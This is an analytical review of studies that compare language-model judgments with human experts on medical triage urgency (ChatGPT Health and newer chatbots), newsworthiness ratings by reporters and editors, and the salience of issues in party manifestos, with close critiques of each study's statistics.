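| Comment, absent → present | 17.9% → 13.4% | 3.3% → 13.3% |
| Obstacle to care, absent → present | 17.0% → 14.3% | 7.1% → 9.6% |
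| White → Black | 14.3% → 17.0% | 9.6% → 7.1% |
| Man → woman | 14.3% → 17.0% | 7.5% → 9.2% |

Only the effect of comments on borderline cases was statistically significant. They led to ten more altered recommendations per hundred responses. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), which is larger than the 4.5 calculated from the pooled counts because it compares responses to the same vignette.

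The abstract describes these comments as minimizing the symptoms, but according to the methods section, some of the comments were false alarms. The recommendations also changed in both directions, with 21 of the 40 changes towards less urgent care. Eight of the 40 happened without any comment, and all but two of the other 32 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted. So the study shows that a relative's opinion can change ChatGPT Health's advice in close cases, but it doesn't show that reassurance often makes the advice unsafe.

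The study also doesn't show that comments have no effect in clear cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that strong clinical signs leave less room for a comment to matter, but they counted only under-triage in these cases. False reassurance should raise under-triage and a false alarm should lower it, so if the clear cases contained both kinds of comment, the effects could have cancelled out. In the ketoacidosis vignette with test results, at least, comments do not explain the errors, since only one of the five under-triaged variants included one.

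Models may differ in how much their advice changes between variants of the same case. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave two general-purpose models all 16 variants of the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes without test results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus did so for 7 of 16 asthma variants and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis variants, and its advice varied most when the message included a comment.

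### The choice of emergencies

The 52% under-triage rate is an average across only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses (88%) and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 (16%). In the study's *Peer Review File*, one referee objected to the small number of emergencies and argued that the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests, because most of the variations hardly affected the answers.

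Ramaswamy and colleagues responded to the first objection by testing four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Pooling these results with those for the original two illnesses would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192), although the researchers ran the extra tests more than two weeks later, possibly on a different version of the model. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would miss real emergencies, because the researchers did not choose the illnesses to match what users ask about.

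*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (2025) compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the British health service's online symptom checker and had a similar result for textbook cases. Both models advised going to hospital in all five emergencies, which included a stroke, sepsis and an ectopic pregnancy.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT Health recognizes classic emergencies but does worse when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. The asthma patient, for example, has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used an inhaler four times with only partial relief. Carbon dioxide is starting to build up in the patient's blood, an early sign that breathing is failing. ChatGPT Health mentioned this sign in one of its explanations but pointed out that the patient could still speak in full sentences. The conclusion fits the results, but two illnesses are too few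 to show a general pattern.

The figure also depends on which answers the physicians accepted as correct. For 12 scenarios, including suspected appendicitis, bleeding in the upper gut and a brief loss of blood flow to the brain, they accepted either C or D. ChatGPT Health chose C in 73% of its responses to these scenarios. If the physicians had accepted only D, the emergency department, for some of these patients, they would have counted many more missed emergencies.

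### One letter or a free answer

The same referee suggested letting the model answer freely and sorting the answers into levels afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the single-letter answer because it makes scoring reproducible, but acknowledged that open conversation might produce more hedged advice. OpenAI made a broader complaint, telling reporters that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

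Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the answer format matters. They used general-purpose models because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where most of the researchers work. In their first experiment, they wrote an asthma case and ran it 25 times on each model in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it answered in free text. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Forcing a choice of letter can therefore cause some models to miss emergencies that they don't miss in free text.

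The second experiment used the original 60 vignettes, in the variant that describes a white man and includes no comment or obstacle to care. Six models answered each vignette in several formats, including the original prompt and two that restated the same facts in a patient's words. Two language models sorted the free-text answers into levels A to D.

| Format | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergency vignettes |
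|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's words, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's words, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

In this experiment, free-text answers made under-triage more common, the reverse of the first experiment. Removing only the answer instructions, with the original wording otherwise unchanged, hardly affected overall accuracy. Requiring a letter as the answer therefore doesn't explain the original result.

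Every free-text answer scored as under-triage still told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no level between going to the emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and the scoring models gave these answers the second. Also, 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient was to check or report. In a real conversation, the patient's reply might have led to the right advice, but the patient might also have stopped reading at "see a doctor today". Fraile Navarro and colleagues accept that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

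They also point out that ChatGPT Health itself under-triaged only one of the four emergency vignettes in this variant, or 25%. This is a weak basis for comparison because ChatGPT Health got the asthma vignette without test results wrong in 15 of its 16 variants, and the one it got right happens to be the one they used.

The re-analysis supports a narrower reading of the 52%, which is that ChatGPT Health repeatedly failed to treat one asthma case as an emergency under one prompt. The rate does not carry over to other models or formats. But the re-analysis gives no reason to think that the public would get better advice in practice. Lin describes a British trial in which 1,298 adults received medical scenarios and used either a chatbot or a source of their choice, typically a search engine. When researchers entered the full scenarios themselves, the chatbots identified 95% of the conditions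 and recommended the right course of action 56% of the time. When members of the public used the chatbots, these figures fell to 34% and 44%, no better than in the group without chatbots. Participants often left out information that the chatbot needed.

### Newer models on respiratory and urological cases

Two studies of newer models report much better results. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in July 2026. Two-thirds of the questions came from public patient inquiries, and the researchers wrote the rest. A third of the questions were high-risk, meaning the patient needed emergency care immediately. The chatbots answered freely, and two respiratory physicians placed each answer on a five-level scale without knowing which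 model had written it.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa with the reference level | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Exact level | 77.3% | 70.7% | 63.3% |
| High-risk questions, acceptable level | 42 of 50 | 36 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| High-risk questions, reported under-triage | 4 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 11 of 50 |

A model can reach a kappa of 0.92 and still miss emergencies, since most of the questions were not emergencies. The paper reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk questions, but its counts are inconsistent. It counts four high-risk answers as neither acceptable nor under-triaged. They cannot be over-triaged, because the reference was already the most urgent level, and only two of the model's 150 answers failed to recommend any level. If the other counts are right, at least two more answers were under-triaged, which makes the rate at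 least 12%. The share of high-risk questions without acceptable advice, 16%, doesn't depend on how those four answers are classified and may matter more to a patient.

Deciding which level of urgency a free-text answer recommends also takes judgment. The two physicians' initial readings agreed at a weighted kappa of 0.89. That measures how clearly the answers could be read, so it isn't an estimate of the best people can do at judging urgency.

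In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six models in Chinese in August 2026. They wrote 50 vignettes about urological problems, half of them emergencies, and submitted each one three times. Two urologists sorted the free-text answers into three levels: emergency department, routine outpatient visit and observation at home.

GPT-5.6 Sol and three of the other models recommended the emergency department in all 75 of their responses to the emergency vignettes. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 70 of 75. Overall accuracy was 91% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 81% for Claude, though no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models had more trouble with milder cases, correctly recommending home observation in 52% to 88% of the responses where it was appropriate, depending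 on the model.

One of Claude's errors resembles the ketoacidosis answers in giving more weight to the mild symptoms than to how the illness might progress. A 58-year-old with diabetes had numbness and swelling between the genitals and anus, with a low fever. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, an infection that destroys tissue and needs surgery quickly. Claude partly attributed the numbness to nerve damage from diabetes and recommended a routine visit "today or tomorrow". It advised emergency care only if the fever rose, the swelling spread or the pain became substantial.

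In some of the urology vignettes, family members offered reassurance or patients played down their symptoms. The study had no matched versions without these cues, so it cannot show whether newer models are less easily swayed by them.

The study designs differ in almost every respect that affects the rate, so the fall from 52% to 8% or 0% does not show progress over half a year.

| | ChatGPT Health | Respiratory study | Urology study |
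|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in 2026 | January | July | August |
| Emergency cases | 4 vignettes, 2 illnesses | 50 questions | 25 vignettes |
| Form of answer | One letter | Free text | Free text |
| Levels | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Next level below emergency | Within 24–48 hours | Same day | Routine outpatient visit |
| Reported under-triage of emergencies | 52% | 8% (ChatGPT-5.5) | 0% (GPT-5.6 Sol), 7% (Claude) |

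The choice of cases probably matters most. ChatGPT Health also had a rate of 0% on textbook emergencies, and the urology set includes conditions with obvious signs, such as a twisted testicle or an inability to urinate. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow specialty, few levels and complete descriptions may have made their task easier. The respiratory scale is stricter in one way, since advising someone with an emergency to see a doctor the same day counts as under-triage.

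The products also differ, since ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, while the later studies used general-purpose chatbots. None of the three studies allowed follow-up questions, so they do not test whether newer models have become better at asking for missing information, which could matter to patients.

The second experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison of ChatGPT Health with general-purpose models. On the same 60 vignettes with the same prompt, ChatGPT Health was correct 80.0% of the time and the six general-purpose models averaged 81.8%. This suggests little difference across the full set between ChatGPT Health and the leading models of early 2026. The vignettes and prompt are public, so researchers could repeat the test on ChatGPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and measure the change.

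## Newsworthiness ratings by reporters, editors and models

Newsworthiness depends on journalists' judgment, so the only available standard is what they say and do. No outcome can show that an editor was wrong about a story in the way that a patient getting worse in the waiting room shows that a triage rating was too low. Some researchers have asked reporters and editors to score the same items as language models. Others have inferred editors' priorities from what newspapers cover and where they place it.

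### News values

Researchers who ask for newsworthiness ratings usually tell raters which criteria to apply. Most of these criteria come from work on news values. *News Values*, an online course text, describes these values as the yardsticks that journalists apply to possible stories. Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge proposed an early set in a 1965 study of foreign news, and Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill revisited it in 2001 and 2017.

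*The Learnability Hierarchy of News Values* (Andersen, 2025) uses ten news values: timeliness, closeness to the audience, impact, negativity, positivity, unexpectedness, the high status of the people involved, a personal angle, superlatives, and consonance (the event fits what the audience expects). Some of these conflict, and the list doesn't weight them, so two editors can apply the same values and still rank two stories differently.

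People also disagree about which news values a text contains. Cheema, Azimi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for News Values Analysis*, had two annotators mark four news values in 20 articles. Kappa averaged 0.41 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.76. The annotators were computer scientists, so journalists might have agreed more.

Andersen had Claude rate how strongly sentences from Danish news expressed particular values, and on 700 sentences its ratings correlated with a human annotator's at 0.69. That is fairly close, but the task is easier than judging newsworthiness because single words can indicate the answer. Small classifiers trained on Claude's ratings recognized unexpectedness best, and they relied on words such as the Danish for "conversely" and "surprise", which can also appear in stories that editors would reject.

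### A system for finding stories

Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, asked for an overall judgment of newsworthiness. They built a system for reporters who have to follow more sources than they can read, and tested it on a narrow subject they knew well, the use of generative AI in newsrooms.

Once a day, the system collects articles that match a list of Google Alerts keywords and sends each article's text to a language model. The model summarizes the article, lists every use of generative AI that it mentions, and describes each one's strengths, problems and effect on the newsroom. It also rates each use from 1 (not newsworthy) to 5 (highly newsworthy). The results go into a spreadsheet for the reporter. A typical run took about 12 minutes and cost about 15 cents.

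The prompt gives four criteria for the rating: relevance to current issues in society, potential to affect many people, potential for controversy, and whether a general audience can understand the item. The last counts twice as much as each of the others.

Before using the system on live news, three of the researchers read 20 trade-press articles, picked out 75 uses of AI and rated them. Five OpenAI models then processed the same articles. The table compares each model's ratings with the three researchers' average ratings, for the uses that the model found and rated.

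| Model | Items found, of 75 | False finds | Exact rating | Within one point | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 65 | 2 | 46% | 92% | 0.46 |
| o3 | 72 | 7 | 44% | 86% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 24 | 37% | 80% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65 | 11 | 16% | 72% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 7 | 14% | 76% | 0.23 |

The best models were good at finding the items but much less reliable at rating them. All five models gave higher ratings on average than the people did. GPT-5 was the newest model but not the best at either task.

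The three people hardly agreed with one another either. Their kappas ranged from 0.034 to 0.290, although they were colleagues who had worked on the same criteria. Plain kappa gives no credit for near misses, so these figures may overstate the disagreement. Still, the average of three ratings that differ this much is a noisy standard.

### How lenient "within one point" is

Hagar and colleagues take the models' high accuracy within one point as a sign that they are useful for coarse sorting. However, this measure is easy to satisfy on a five-point scale, because a rater who gives everything a 3 misses only the items that people rated 1 or 5.

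This rater's performance depends on how often people use the ends of the scale. The first two rows below are invented distributions, and the third is an estimate for the study.

| Human ratings | Always 3, exact | Always 3, within one point |
|---|---|---|
| All five levels equally common | 20% | 60% |
| 5% at each end, 25% at 2 and at 4, 40% at 3 | 40% | 90% |
| Estimate for Hagar and colleagues | 43–54% | 93–97% |

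The estimate comes from two published error measures. One is the root mean squared error, which was 0.903 for o4-mini. The other is R², which compares a model's squared error with that of a rater who gives every item the human average:

R² = 1 − (model's mean squared error) / (variance of the human ratings)

o4-mini had an R² of −0.81 and a root-mean-square error of 0.903. These figures imply that the average human ratings had a variance of 0.903² / 1.81, or 0.45, and a standard deviation of 0.67. The figures for the other four models give nearly the same result. The human averages were therefore close together, and few can have been near 1 or 5.

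The last row assumes that the human averages follow a bell curve centred between 2.5 and 3.5. It also assumes that the researchers rounded the averages before looking for matches, which they presumably did, since the average of three whole numbers is seldom whole. Under these assumptions, always answering 3 would match or beat o4-mini, the best of the five models, on accuracy within one point. If the centre were 2, always answering 3 would score only about 77%, but always answering 2 would score about 99%.

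All five models had a negative R², which means their squared errors were larger than if they had given every item the average human rating. This shows the same problem without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

A constant rating is useless to a reporter, though, because it doesn't help them decide what to read first. The correlations are better evidence of whether a model can help with that. A correlation of 0.52 means that o3's ordering of the items partly resembled people's, even though its ratings were too high. Stretching and shifting o3's ratings to best fit the human ones would have raised R² from −1.24 to 0.27. A newsroom could make that correction with a few dozen rated examples.

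### A week of live news

Hagar and colleagues then ran the system with o3 for a week. It processed 89 articles and extracted 274 uses of AI. One of the researchers, a reporter who covers this subject, looked at a random sample of 20.

Agreement was much lower than in the first test. The ratings matched exactly in 26.7% of cases and within one point in 46.7%. These percentages correspond to 4 and 7 items out of 15, so the comparison probably left out five of the 20. In the other eight cases, the model and the reporter were at least two points apart. Their average ratings were still almost equal (3.27 and 3.47) because the model's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. A result of 7 in 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 73%, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

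The model typically overrated vague descriptions of something technically new, such as "AI-driven investigative tools". The reporter wanted far more detail before considering a story. The model underrated items when it gave too little weight to practical impact compared with technical innovation. It rated concrete tools that had clearly changed how a newsroom worked below more sophisticated ideas that lacked detail.

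Part of this difference may come from the reporter applying criteria that weren't in the model's prompt. The prompt doesn't list concreteness as a criterion, and it gives double weight to being understandable, which a vague description can easily be. It does include impact, but on "many people", and a new workflow in one newsroom may not seem to qualify. The pattern is also based on one person's comments about a handful of items.

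The system did find some good leads. If a rating of 4 or 5 counts as high, the reporter also gave high ratings to half of the items the model rated high, and the model gave high ratings to half of the items the reporter rated high. Three items that both rated high were new to the reporter. All three described an explicit effect on a newsroom and gave specific details about how it used the tool. However, four of the 20 items were duplicates, because the model read each article separately and could not detect when two described the same thing.

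Results may differ for other material. In a 2023 test by Nicholas Diakopoulos, one of the researchers behind the news-discovery system, ChatGPT's newsworthiness ratings of scientific abstracts correlated highly with experts' ratings (cited in Kang, Vos and colleagues, 2026, *Going with the Mainstream*).

### Editors at European public broadcasters

Much larger panels of raters allow a better estimate of how far journalists agree. *Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025) compared eight models with editors from European public broadcasters. The editors belong to a project that exchanges about two thousand news stories a day, and its organizers want software to select the ones that best reflect public-service values.

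Mel and Noir drew 30 articles at random from the project's database and invited 30 editors to rate them. Twenty-seven took part, and the overall completion rate was 68.9%. Some editors rated nearly every article, while one rated only three. The raters scored each article on four criteria:

- In-depth analysis: the story explains an important issue with expert analysis based on facts.
- Diversity: it covers an under-reported community and adds new voices.
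- Cross-border relevance: it matters to a wider European audience.
- Forward-looking: it shows constructive or innovative approaches to a common problem.

These criteria for promoting articles after publication differ from ordinary news values. For example, a major murder trial could be the top story on every news bulletin but score zero for diversity.

The scoring is also more like a checklist than an overall impression. For in-depth analysis, the guide gives one point each for verifiable facts, essential details, an expert voice, at least two named sources, and broader insights. An article can score from 0 to 5, although the paper describes the scale as 1 to 5. More than half of the editors' diversity ratings were 0.

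Mel and Noir measured the editors' agreement with an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between articles. Their version applies to the average of the whole panel and also counts it as disagreement when one editor is stricter than another. The values look high, but a panel's average is much more reliable than one editor's scores. If *R* is the reliability of the average of *k* editors, the reliability of a single editor is

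R / (k − (k − 1)R)

The researchers left out editors who had rated too few articles, so each figure is based on fewer editors than the full panel. The table shows what the published values imply for a single editor if 10 or 20 editors remained.

| Criterion | Panel average | One editor, if k = 10 | One editor, if k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Cross-border relevance | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
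| Diversity | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Forward-looking | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

A panel of this size gives a dependable score for analytical depth and a usable one for the other criteria, but a single editor's scores are not usable, at least for diversity and forward-looking stories. Editors disagree partly because some are stricter than others. One editor's averages ran from 0.18 for diversity to 1.89 for in-depth analysis, while another averaged 3.2 for diversity and 3.7 for cross-border relevance.

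The models came closest to the editors on the two criteria on which the editors agreed most, in-depth analysis and cross-border relevance. They tended to score diversity lower than the editors did, and some consistently scored forward-looking stories lower. Mel and Noir suggest that models have trouble with these qualities unless the text makes them explicit. Editors may have the same trouble, since they agreed less with one another on these criteria. The models were also given a longer guide than the editors, with detailed conditions and examples, because the project's editors were expected to need less explanation.

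Mel and Noir give figures only for the top of the ranking. They averaged the editors' scores, took the five highest-scoring articles, and counted how many were also in each model's top five. Qwen 72B and Mistral Nemo matched the editors most closely. The paper reports their overlap as 75%, which is impossible with five articles, and its list of selections shows four out of five. Three other models, including GPT-4o, shared three articles with the editors, and the remaining three shared two.

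Two random selections of five articles from the same 30 would share fewer than one on average. They would share at least four less than 0.1% of the time, so the best results are clearly better than chance. But they would share at least two 18% of the time, so the three weakest models' results are hard to distinguish from chance.

Six of the eight models ranked an article in their top five that the editors did not. Another article was in the editors' top five but in only one model's. So the models probably share some preferences that the editors don't, although two articles are too few to show what those preferences are.

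All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and they and the editors worked from English translations, which may have removed some local nuance.

### Choosing which missing people to cover

In *Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models*, Long, McCray and colleagues (2025) told eight models to act as assignment editors in Charlotte, Minneapolis or Phoenix. In each trial, a model read 20 fictional missing-person cases and could choose only a fixed number, such as two, four or five, for in-depth reporting. The researchers assigned race and gender to the cases at random, so any consistent preference for a race or gender had to come from the model.

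Long and colleagues chose missing-person cases because critics have long accused American news organizations of giving too much attention to missing white women. When the cases stated the person's race, all but one of the models picked Black people more often than white people, GPT-4o by about two to one. When only a name hinted at race, the difference mostly disappeared. Long and colleagues suggest that training against social bias may have overcorrected, but they could not test this. In a later poster on newer models, they report that most still favored cases with a Black missing person, though how strongly depended on the instructions.

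The models also disagreed with each other about which cases mattered. Children made up about 75% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's selections and about 25% of o3-mini's. GPT-4o almost never chose anyone over 65. None of the models gave much weight to signs of foul play, which often turn such cases into big stories.

No journalists chose from the same 20 cases, so the experiment can't measure agreement with people. It compares the models with a pattern that other researchers found in real coverage, where cases differ in many ways besides race. But it does show that a newsroom's choice of model could change which stories it pursues, even with identical instructions.

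Journalists also differ among themselves. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o questions from an international survey of journalists and compared its answers with those of journalists in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Its answers were closest to those of politically centrist, full-time journalists whose employers had a background in television, and less close to those of right-leaning or part-time journalists and those without a degree. The survey covers the profession's role, methods and ethics but not which stories deserve coverage, so a model could answer like centrist journalists without choosing the same stories.

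### Homepages as evidence of editors' priorities

Editors also show what they consider important when they lay out a page. The most important articles usually go near the top and the left, and they get more space, larger type and pictures. In *NewsHomepages*, Welsh, Kaz and colleagues (2025) collected these choices by archiving 363,340 snapshots of the homepages of more than 3,000 news sites, taken twice a day.

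The researchers first trained software to draw a box around everything on the page that belongs to one article. They then paired neighbouring articles and trained a small language model to predict from their text which one the editors had made more prominent. They used pairs because an article's place depends on what else is in the news. A story that leads the page on a quiet Sunday might be halfway down it the day after an election.

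On *New York Times* homepages, the best model had an F1 score of 93% at predicting which of two articles took up more space. The score fell to 75% when the researchers combined size with position. For 13 outlets whose results the paper lists, accuracy ranged from 57% to 82%.

The 93% probably overstates how well a model can recognize importance. The model read each article's text as it appeared on the homepage. Editors often add a summary under the headline of an article they want to emphasize, which makes the article's box larger and its text longer. A model could therefore do well just by choosing the longer text. Removing the summaries, or pairing articles whose texts are equally long, would show how much of the accuracy comes from the content.

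Homepage placement also depends on more than editors' views of importance. Welsh and colleagues mention audience figures and editorial mandates, and note that some parts of many homepages show no consistent editorial policy. An article with a striking photograph can get more space. Layout therefore reflects an editor's priorities among the stories available that day, mixed with the site's design and what readers click on.

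The researchers also had the models for nine outlets rank the same sets of articles. The models trained on Breitbart, a right-leaning site, and *Mother Jones*, a left-leaning magazine, were among the pairs that agreed most. This is weak evidence that the two outlets' editors would agree, because the Breitbart model had learned very little. It was right on 69% of its test pairs, and the published scores imply that always giving the more common answer would have been right on at least 68%. The two models may agree because they both respond to something superficial, such as length. Welsh and colleagues acknowledge that only a test with editors could settle how well their models reproduce an outlet's preferences.

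### Coverage of city policies

Editors first decide whether to cover something at all. Spangher, Ferrara and colleagues studied this decision with older models in *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents* (2023). They collected 13,089 policy proposals that came before San Francisco's Board of Supervisors between 2013 and 2023, and used software to match them with articles in the *San Francisco Chronicle*. The *Chronicle* covered about 8% of the proposals. At a typical meeting, the board considered 50 to 60 proposals, and the *Chronicle* covered one to three of them.

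The researchers trained a small version of GPT-3 to predict coverage from a proposal's text and what people said about it at the meeting, then tested it on later meetings. On average, its ten highest-ranked proposals included 64% of those the *Chronicle* later covered. Ten drawn at random from a meeting with 55 proposals would include about 18%. GPT-4, without any training on the *Chronicle*'s choices, reached 41%. It did well on subjects of national interest, such as the response to COVID-19, but missed local ones, such as a scooter ban and the renaming of a street.

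GPT-4 may have scored lower because it had no way of knowing what this newspaper's readers care about, rather than because its news judgment was worse. The trained model had seen hundreds of examples. Spangher and colleagues also tested two experienced journalists from other cities, who were in a similar position to GPT-4. They gave the journalists sets of proposals, a third of which had received coverage, and asked them to pick those. The journalists' F1 score was 63% and the trained model's was 59%, while calling every proposal newsworthy would have scored 50%. The journalists agreed only modestly with each other (kappa = 0.36).

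Covering a proposal takes a reporter's time, so coverage is good evidence that the newspaper considered the proposal worth reporting. But coverage also depends on how many reporters the paper has, what else happened that week, and whether anyone noticed the proposal. An important proposal that every reporter overlooked is labeled not newsworthy, so a model trained on past coverage will learn to give similar proposals low ratings. The labels also contain errors. The matching software reached an F1 score of only 68% when the researchers checked it against links that journalists had made by hand.

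In a final test, the two journalists compared the trained model's ten top-ranked proposals from a meeting with ten random ones and said which they might write about. They preferred the model's list 84% of the time. They did not know the other list was random, but it was easy to beat, since ten random proposals would usually include at most one that the *Chronicle* had covered. The researchers did not compare the model's list with one made by a San Francisco reporter.

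## The importance of issues in party manifestos

Parties set out their plans in manifestos before elections, and political scientists use these documents to estimate how much each issue matters to a party. In the long-running Manifesto Project, trained coders assign each sentence of a manifesto to a policy category, and the project treats the share of sentences about an issue as that issue's salience. In expert surveys, such as the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, specialists on a country rate its parties using everything they know about them. Benoit and Laver compared a language model's judgments with both kinds of estimate.

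How much parties care about each issue, or its salience, can decide who governs, even if their positions stay the same. Benoit and Laver imagine three parties, A, B and C, that differ on economic and social policy, and none has a majority. If all three care equally about both policies, A and C are the most likely to govern together. If B and C care far more about the economy than about social policy, they can govern together because both get the economic policy they want. If A cares mostly about the economy and B mostly about social policy, they can make a deal that gives each its way on the policy it cares about.

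### Positions one at a time, salience all at once

The study builds on earlier work on party positions. In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) had three models write a 300- to 400-word summary of what each of 235 manifestos says about a single issue, then score the summary on a seven-point scale. They could take the issues one by one because a party's position on an issue, unlike the issue's share of salience, does not depend on the other issues. On five of the six issues, the models' average scores correlated with the experts' at about 0.90, close to the human ceiling, which the researchers estimated by splitting the experts into two groups and correlating the groups' ratings.

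The same procedure would not work for salience. A summary of the passages on immigration leaves out the rest of the manifesto, so a reader can't tell whether immigration is the main theme or a minor one.

Benoit and Laver therefore put each whole manifesto into a single prompt. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from June 2025, because it accepted the longest inputs of the models available to them. They gave it 246 manifestos from 21 countries, in 22 languages. The manifestos ranged in length from 391 to 246,338 words and punctuation marks. The six issues were economic policy, social policy, immigration, the European Union, the environment, and decentralization (how power is divided between national, regional and local government).

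### Four formats on the same manifestos

Gemini judged the issues in the four formats described at the start: free scores from 0 to 10, an importance budget, a ranking, and pairwise choices turned into Plackett–Luce weights. The table shows how each set of judgments correlated with the experts' ratings. The last column compares Gemini's budget with expert ratings that Benoit and Laver converted to a budget.

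| Issue | Free scores | Budget | Ranking | Pairwise | Budget, experts rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic policy | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Social policy | 0.17 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Environment | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Immigration | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| European Union | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Decentralization | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
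| Average | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

(The averages use Fisher's z, a transformation that allows for the uneven spacing of the correlation scale.)

Each correlation compares Gemini's and the experts' weights for one issue across manifestos. The correlation for the environment, for example, is high if Gemini gives the environment more weight for the same parties as the experts do. These correlations do not show whether Gemini ranks the six issues correctly for any one party.

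The free-score format is closest to the survey format, since the experts could also call every issue very important, but the budget matched the experts slightly better. One reason may be that the free scores vary little. Economic policy averaged 9.53 out of 10 and social policy 9.43, which leaves little room for differences between parties. In more than half of the manifestos, Gemini gave the same free score to three or more issues, compared with about 21% for the budget. Only the pairwise format is clearly worse. The first three averages are close, and the draft gives no confidence intervals, so their order could easily change in another sample.

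Benoit and Laver rescaled the experts' ratings by dividing each one by the sum of that party's ratings. For example, ratings of 9, 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3 add up to 40, so each 9 becomes 0.225 and the 3 becomes 0.075. They could do this for only 72 manifestos, because the surveys often asked about only three or four of the issues. The average correlation on those manifestos was 0.63. They regard this as the like-for-like comparison and recommend the budget because of it.

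The rise from 0.48 to 0.63 may not all come from rescaling, because the set of manifestos changed too. Correlating Gemini's budget with the experts' original ratings for the same 72 manifestos would separate the two effects, but the draft doesn't report this. Because shares have a fixed total, agreement on one issue also affects agreement on others. If Gemini and the experts both give immigration most of a party's total, both have less left for the economy, so their economic scores will agree better. This may partly explain why the correlation for economic policy rose so much, from 0.37 to 0.68.

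### Near-ties in pairwise choice

Benoit and Laver had expected the pairwise format to do better. Their main explanation for its poor results is that many issues were nearly tied, which a forced choice hides. The free scores were bunched close together, which suggests that near-ties were common.

Near-ties cannot fully explain the drop from 0.45 to 0.27, because the ranking also did not allow ties and did about as well as the budget. If Gemini's pairwise choices are consistent, they contain the same information as a ranking, since the first issue beats all the others, the second beats all but the first, and so on. The drop must therefore come from inconsistent choices or from the step that turns wins into weights.

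That step can exaggerate the difference between two nearly equal issues. The fitted weights averaged 0.39 for economic policy, 0.32 for social policy and 0.12 for the environment, with the remaining three at 0.05 or 0.06. Suppose economic and social policy are almost equal in two manifestos, and Gemini happens to rank economic policy higher in one and social policy higher in the other. In a ranking, each issue moves by one place out of seven (the seventh issue was a control). When weights fall this steeply, the same swap can be a large change, while a real difference between fourth and sixth place hardly changes the weights, and both effects distort an ordinary correlation.

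Researchers could test this by correlating the experts' ratings with each issue's number of wins instead of its weight. They could also repeat each comparison several times, since near-tied issues should then split their wins and end up with similar weights. Benoit and Laver suggest that pairwise choice is better suited to cases where nobody can score the items directly, or where only some pairs are available.

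### From social policy to the environment

When both sides use the budget format, the correlation ranges from 0.24 for social policy to 0.81 for the environment, a larger difference than between any two formats. The correlation for immigration is also high in every format. Benoit and Laver suggest that the importance of these two issues is unmistakable for some parties, such as the environment for green parties and immigration for far-right parties.

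The researchers tested the idea by computing the correlations within groups of parties. For immigration, Gemini and the experts agreed significantly better on far-right parties than on others. For the environment, the correlation among green parties was low because both Gemini and the experts gave nearly all of them high scores, so the scores varied little. The researchers infer that green parties are not behind the strong overall result, but this doesn't follow, because a cluster of parties that both Gemini and the experts rate very high can raise the correlation for the whole sample even if there is no correlation within the cluster. Recomputing the overall correlation without the green parties would show whether they are behind it.

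The low figure for social policy may be partly due to differing definitions. The prompt defined social policy for Gemini as covering welfare, healthcare, education, equality and culture. But when Benoit and Laver matched the Manifesto Project's categories to the survey questions, they used a scale from socially liberal to socially conservative and counted the expansion of the welfare state as economic policy. If the experts also had liberal and conservative values in mind, they and Gemini were rating different things. Almost every manifesto discusses schools and hospitals at length, but parties differ a great deal in how much they care about issues such as traditional morality.

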